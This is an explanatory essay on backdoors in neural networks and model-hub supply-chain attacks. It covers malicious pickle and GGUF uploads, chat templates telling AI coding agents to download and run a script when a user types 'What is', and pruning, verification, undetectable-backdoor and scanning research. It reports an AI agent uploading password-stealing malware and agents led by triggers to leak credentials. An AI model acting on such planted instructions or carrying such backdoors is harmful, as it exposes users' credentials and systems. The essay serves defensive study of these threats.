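Most malicious uploads that security companies report contain harmful code. *BadNets* describes a different threat, in which the weights themselves are harmful.

The best-known route for malicious code is pickle, a file format that PyTorch, a popular framework, has long used for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call ordinary Python functions, so opening the file may run an attacker's program. Hugging Face lists the functions each pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones, but warns in *Pickle Scanning* that its scanner is "not 100% foolproof". The company also scans every file for malware at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning*, and shows results from outside firms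 such as JFrog. It developed a simpler format, safetensors, as an alternative to pickle, but moving a BadNet's weights into that format would leave the backdoor intact.

Two cases from November 2026 show how code attacks get past these checks. In the first, an AI agent uploaded a fake "tuned" Llama model that was really a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran 14 seconds later on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's credentials. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model, which had no weights and triggered no warning on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the hub disabled all 13 repositories that day and that JFrog, which discovered them, found no real victims. One of the methods worked only if the user had turned on an option to trust code that comes with a model.

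The second case involved GGUF files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had hidden a Windows remote-control program after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models doesn't read. On 26 November the account changed the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The word "victims" doesn't fit everyone who downloaded these files, because downloads from before that date had the hidden program but not the template that activated it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face later disabled all five models,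 but a copy of one stayed up on Ollama, another model-sharing site, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

The other three models are closer to the attack in *BadNets* because they use a trigger phrase. Their templates contained an instruction for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". But the instruction is readable text, so a scanner that checks the template can find it, whereas a trained backdoor is spread across the weights.

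Signatures could prevent some template attacks if they cover the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studied an attack that alters the files around a model after its developer has signed the weights. Signing the whole package and checking it before each use would stop that attack, but few people do this on open hubs, where they treat templates and settings as freely editable. Signing wouldn't have stopped Mir2k, who uploaded the files and could have signed them too.

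Düzgün's five repositories also don't indicate how many models on the hub have backdoored weights. That search was for hidden programs and rigged templates, and a network like the road-sign BadNet contains neither.

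## What can a user do when the trainer is not trusted?

A user can try to clean the model, scan it for backdoors, or demand a proof that someone ran it correctly. Each helps in some cases, but no known method can certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Digital signatures don't help with this problem, because they show only that a model is the file its developer released, not that the developer was honest.

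In their 2019 article, Gu and colleagues therefore proposed detecting or disabling backdoors in models from untrusted sources, in addition to secure hosting. They called this second defence "more challenging" and cited early attempts at it, including one from their own group.

### Fine-pruning

In *BadNets*, the trigger activated certain neurons that stayed almost silent on ordinary road signs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to disable backdoors by removing such neurons. The user needs only the model and some clean, labelled examples:

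1. Run the clean examples through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Briefly retrain the remaining network on clean examples.

The first three steps, called pruning, worked fairly well against an attacker who didn't expect them. On a face recogniser, where a pair of sunglasses triggered the attack, they cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% and lowered accuracy by about 4%. The success rate fell from 77% to 13% on a network that recognised spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% on one for road signs.

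An attacker who expects pruning can remove the dormant neurons first and train the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay dormant. The user prunes the decoys, but the backdoor survives in neurons that the normal task also needs. By the time pruning disabled this version of the face backdoor, accuracy on ordinary faces was below 23%.

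Retraining alone has the opposite weakness. It changes only neurons that some training example activates, so clean examples leave the dormant neurons of an ordinary backdoor untouched. They do activate the neurons that hold the backdoor in the decoy attack. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. The table gives the attacker's success rate:

| Task and attack | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
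|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 points, and raised it on road signs. Liu and colleagues call it a "fully effective defense", but the road-sign results don't support that description. Liu and colleagues point out that the road-sign attacker had an easier goal, since any wrong label counted as a success. The measure of attack success also exaggerates how much of the backdoor remained. It counts the whole relative drop in accuracy when a sticker is present, so even the honest network in *BadNets* would score about 9%.

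They also conceded that they had no guarantee against a cleverer attacker, who might choose weights that clean retraining would improve without disturbing the backdoor. They tested only convolutional networks, so they couldn't say whether the method would work on other kinds.

### Backdoors written by hand

*BadNets* allowed for an attacker who sets the weights by hand, but its experiments, like most later ones, planted backdoors through poisoned training examples. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edited the weights of trained image networks directly. They picked neurons that contributed little to the normal task, increased certain weights until those neurons responded strongly to the trigger, and connected the neurons to the label they wanted. They then shifted the neurons' outputs to about zero on ordinary inputs, so that retraining would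 barely change them.

This took 50 to 250 sample images and a few minutes on the simpler networks. The backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Defences that look for poisoned training data can't catch them, because no training data was poisoned.

Hong and colleagues also tested fine-pruning. Their handcrafted backdoors still worked 81% to 96% of the time afterwards, and ordinary poisoned ones 69% to 98%. Fine-pruning did much worse here than in 2018, even against the type of attack it was designed to stop. But the main text describes only pruning, up to a 5% loss of accuracy, and not the retraining that should follow, so they may not have tested the full method. In a separate test of retraining without pruning, the handcrafted backdoors still worked 88% to 100% of the time.

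The two papers differ on how closely a neural network resembles ordinary software. Liu and colleagues think networks are easier to clean, because retraining can rebuild a network's function automatically, whereas a person has to rewrite a suspicious program. Hong and colleagues compare an outsourced network to a compiled program from a stranger, in which no automatic tool can find every backdoor. They accept that some defence could detect any particular backdoor, but expect an attacker who knows the defence to design around it. They also note that enough retraining would erase any backdoor. Liu and colleagues give no such guarantee for retraining alone, but say that adding enough random noise to the weights first would erase the backdoor. Either way, the user would in effect be training the network from scratch, which outsourcing was supposed to avoid.

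### What SafetyNets proves

A user can also make the untrusted party prove that its work is correct. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) considered a cloud company that runs a network for a customer. The company might save money by secretly using a smaller network, or malware on its servers might change the answers.

The customer and the cloud both have the agreed weights. As with the verifiable chips, the customer checks the answer layer by layer with random questions. The claim about each layer takes the form of a very long sum, which the customer can check without adding it up. Suppose the cloud claims that

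y = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over every way of setting the n variables to 0 or 1. The cloud first sends a polynomial h(x₁), which is the same sum with x₁ left open. The customer checks that h(0) + h(1) = y, picks a random number q, and asks the cloud to prove that h(q) is correct. That is a sum with one variable fewer. After n rounds, the customer has only a single value of g to check. A false claim survives with a probability of at most nd/p, where d is the degree of g and p is the large prime that sets the range of numbers in use.

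In the experiments, the chance of missing a wrong answer was below one in a billion. Checking took the customer 8 to 82 times less computing time than running the network, and producing the proof added about 5% to the cloud's work. But the networks had only three or four layers, and they had to use whole numbers and replace the usual function inside each neuron with squaring.

Ghodsi and colleagues note that SafetyNets can't catch mistakes that come from the model itself. It therefore protects a customer who trusts the weights but not the company running them, which is the reverse of the problem in *BadNets*. Hong and colleagues suggest that trainers could supply a similar proof that they followed a prescribed training procedure. They consider this impractical for now, partly because hardware adds small random differences to every training run.

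### Undetectable backdoors

Even a proof of training might not be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide some backdoors so well that no efficient test will find them. They proved this in two settings that differ greatly in scope.

The first result applies to any classifier, provided the user tests it only by feeding it inputs. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a hidden digital signature, for example in the last digits of a loan application's amount, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

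Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this component from someone who examines the weights. *BadNets* ruled out a similar addition, a parallel network, because users who had specified the architecture would probably notice it. But people who download a stranger's model did not specify its architecture, so they have less to compare it with.

The second result holds even if the user has all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of them computes

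h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret direction, so that adding a secret vector k to the input changes every gᵢ·x by a whole number plus roughly a half. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ones drawn honestly would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard.

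This trainer uses the right data and follows the right procedure, but cheats when generating random numbers. A proof of training would therefore have to cover how those numbers were generated, or the user would have to supply them.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because they didn't show that scanners must miss every backdoor. Their second result also doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as language models. They left open whether a backdoor of this type could survive such training.

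### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to detect a trigger to neutralise it. One such method, analysed in the 2022 paper, runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input very slightly, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, used an older idea, which they illustrate with a faulty calculator. Suppose it adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks for

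(x + u) + (y − u)

This requires three calculations, each with a 15% chance of error, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the calculator gets wrong. An attacker who chose x and y can't control which inputs the calculator receives, since they depend on u.

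The paper proves that related methods can remove backdoors from models, including undetectable backdoors. The methods require no assumptions about the trainer, but the task's correct answers must lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a fairly simple yes-or-no rule such as a small decision tree. Nobody has shown that reading road signs or writing code has such a structure, so for those tasks the methods are promising but not yet a usable defence.

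### Scanning today's models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in finished models. Work began in 2020. Teams built detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour, and was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew. But in a language model, the search can be too large to carry out. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers of just five pieces, and a trigger can also be an abstract concept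 or the context of a conversation.

Scanners for language models have achieved perfect scores, but only under favourable conditions. In one round, every backdoor in the test models worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated those models from clean ones without error. When the organisers tried the same detectors on models whose backdoors worked less often, the results varied widely and the worst detector did about as well as guessing, though that comparison used only 12 models. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

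A positive scan doesn't prove that the trainer was dishonest. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models can develop similar weaknesses by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Removing a known backdoor is also an unsolved problem, because the user can't be certain that all of it is gone. Reese and colleagues recommend combining measures, including checks on a model's origin, tests by people who try to make it misbehave, and monitoring during use.

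Inspecting the training data, if the developer shares it, may not reveal a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* found that clean data can strengthen one. In one experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the original lists had no such effect.

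The paper explains this by supposing that the model's tendency to use German is a × (number task) + b × (Michael). The suspicious lists always involve both the task and Michael, so they determine only the sum a + b, and training tends to assign most of it to a. The clean lists involve the task without German, which pushes a towards zero, so b must make up the rest of the sum. The model then speaks German whenever Michael appears, even in conversations unrelated to numbers.

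An auditor who tested the first data set by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly approve it. The test might still catch the problem, since a different model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German habit without any clean data in one run with 100,000 suspicious lists. The experiments show that checking data sets separately is risky, but they don't show that a scan of the finished model would fail.

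### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

American companies that use Chinese open-weight models face, on a large scale, the question of whether to trust the trainer. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report that warned against using these models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and predicted that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

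One of the report's findings closely resembles the argument of *BadNets*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee write that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This describes a possibility, not the discovery of a backdoor. The chairmen object to the developers themselves, who they say work under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party. Better signatures wouldn't address that objection, because they could only confirm that a model came from a particular developer, such as Alibaba.

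The case for using the models is mostly practical. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen themselves saw no American open-weight model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps it with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

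Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Moving a model to different servers doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. But a company that has the weights can also scan, prune and retrain the model, while customers who can only send questions to a closed model have to leave most of that to its owner. Reese and colleagues see a serious risk in open-weight models because users have little or no control over their training, but add that commercial models are vulnerable too.

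In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report by the state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Neither claim establishes whether the models are safe.

The damage a backdoor can do also depends on what a company lets the model do. Another of Airbnb's Qwen models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and a backdoor there might distort some summaries. A coding agent with access to passwords could do far more damage, as in the experiments where a trigger comment made an agent send its user's credentials to an attacker.
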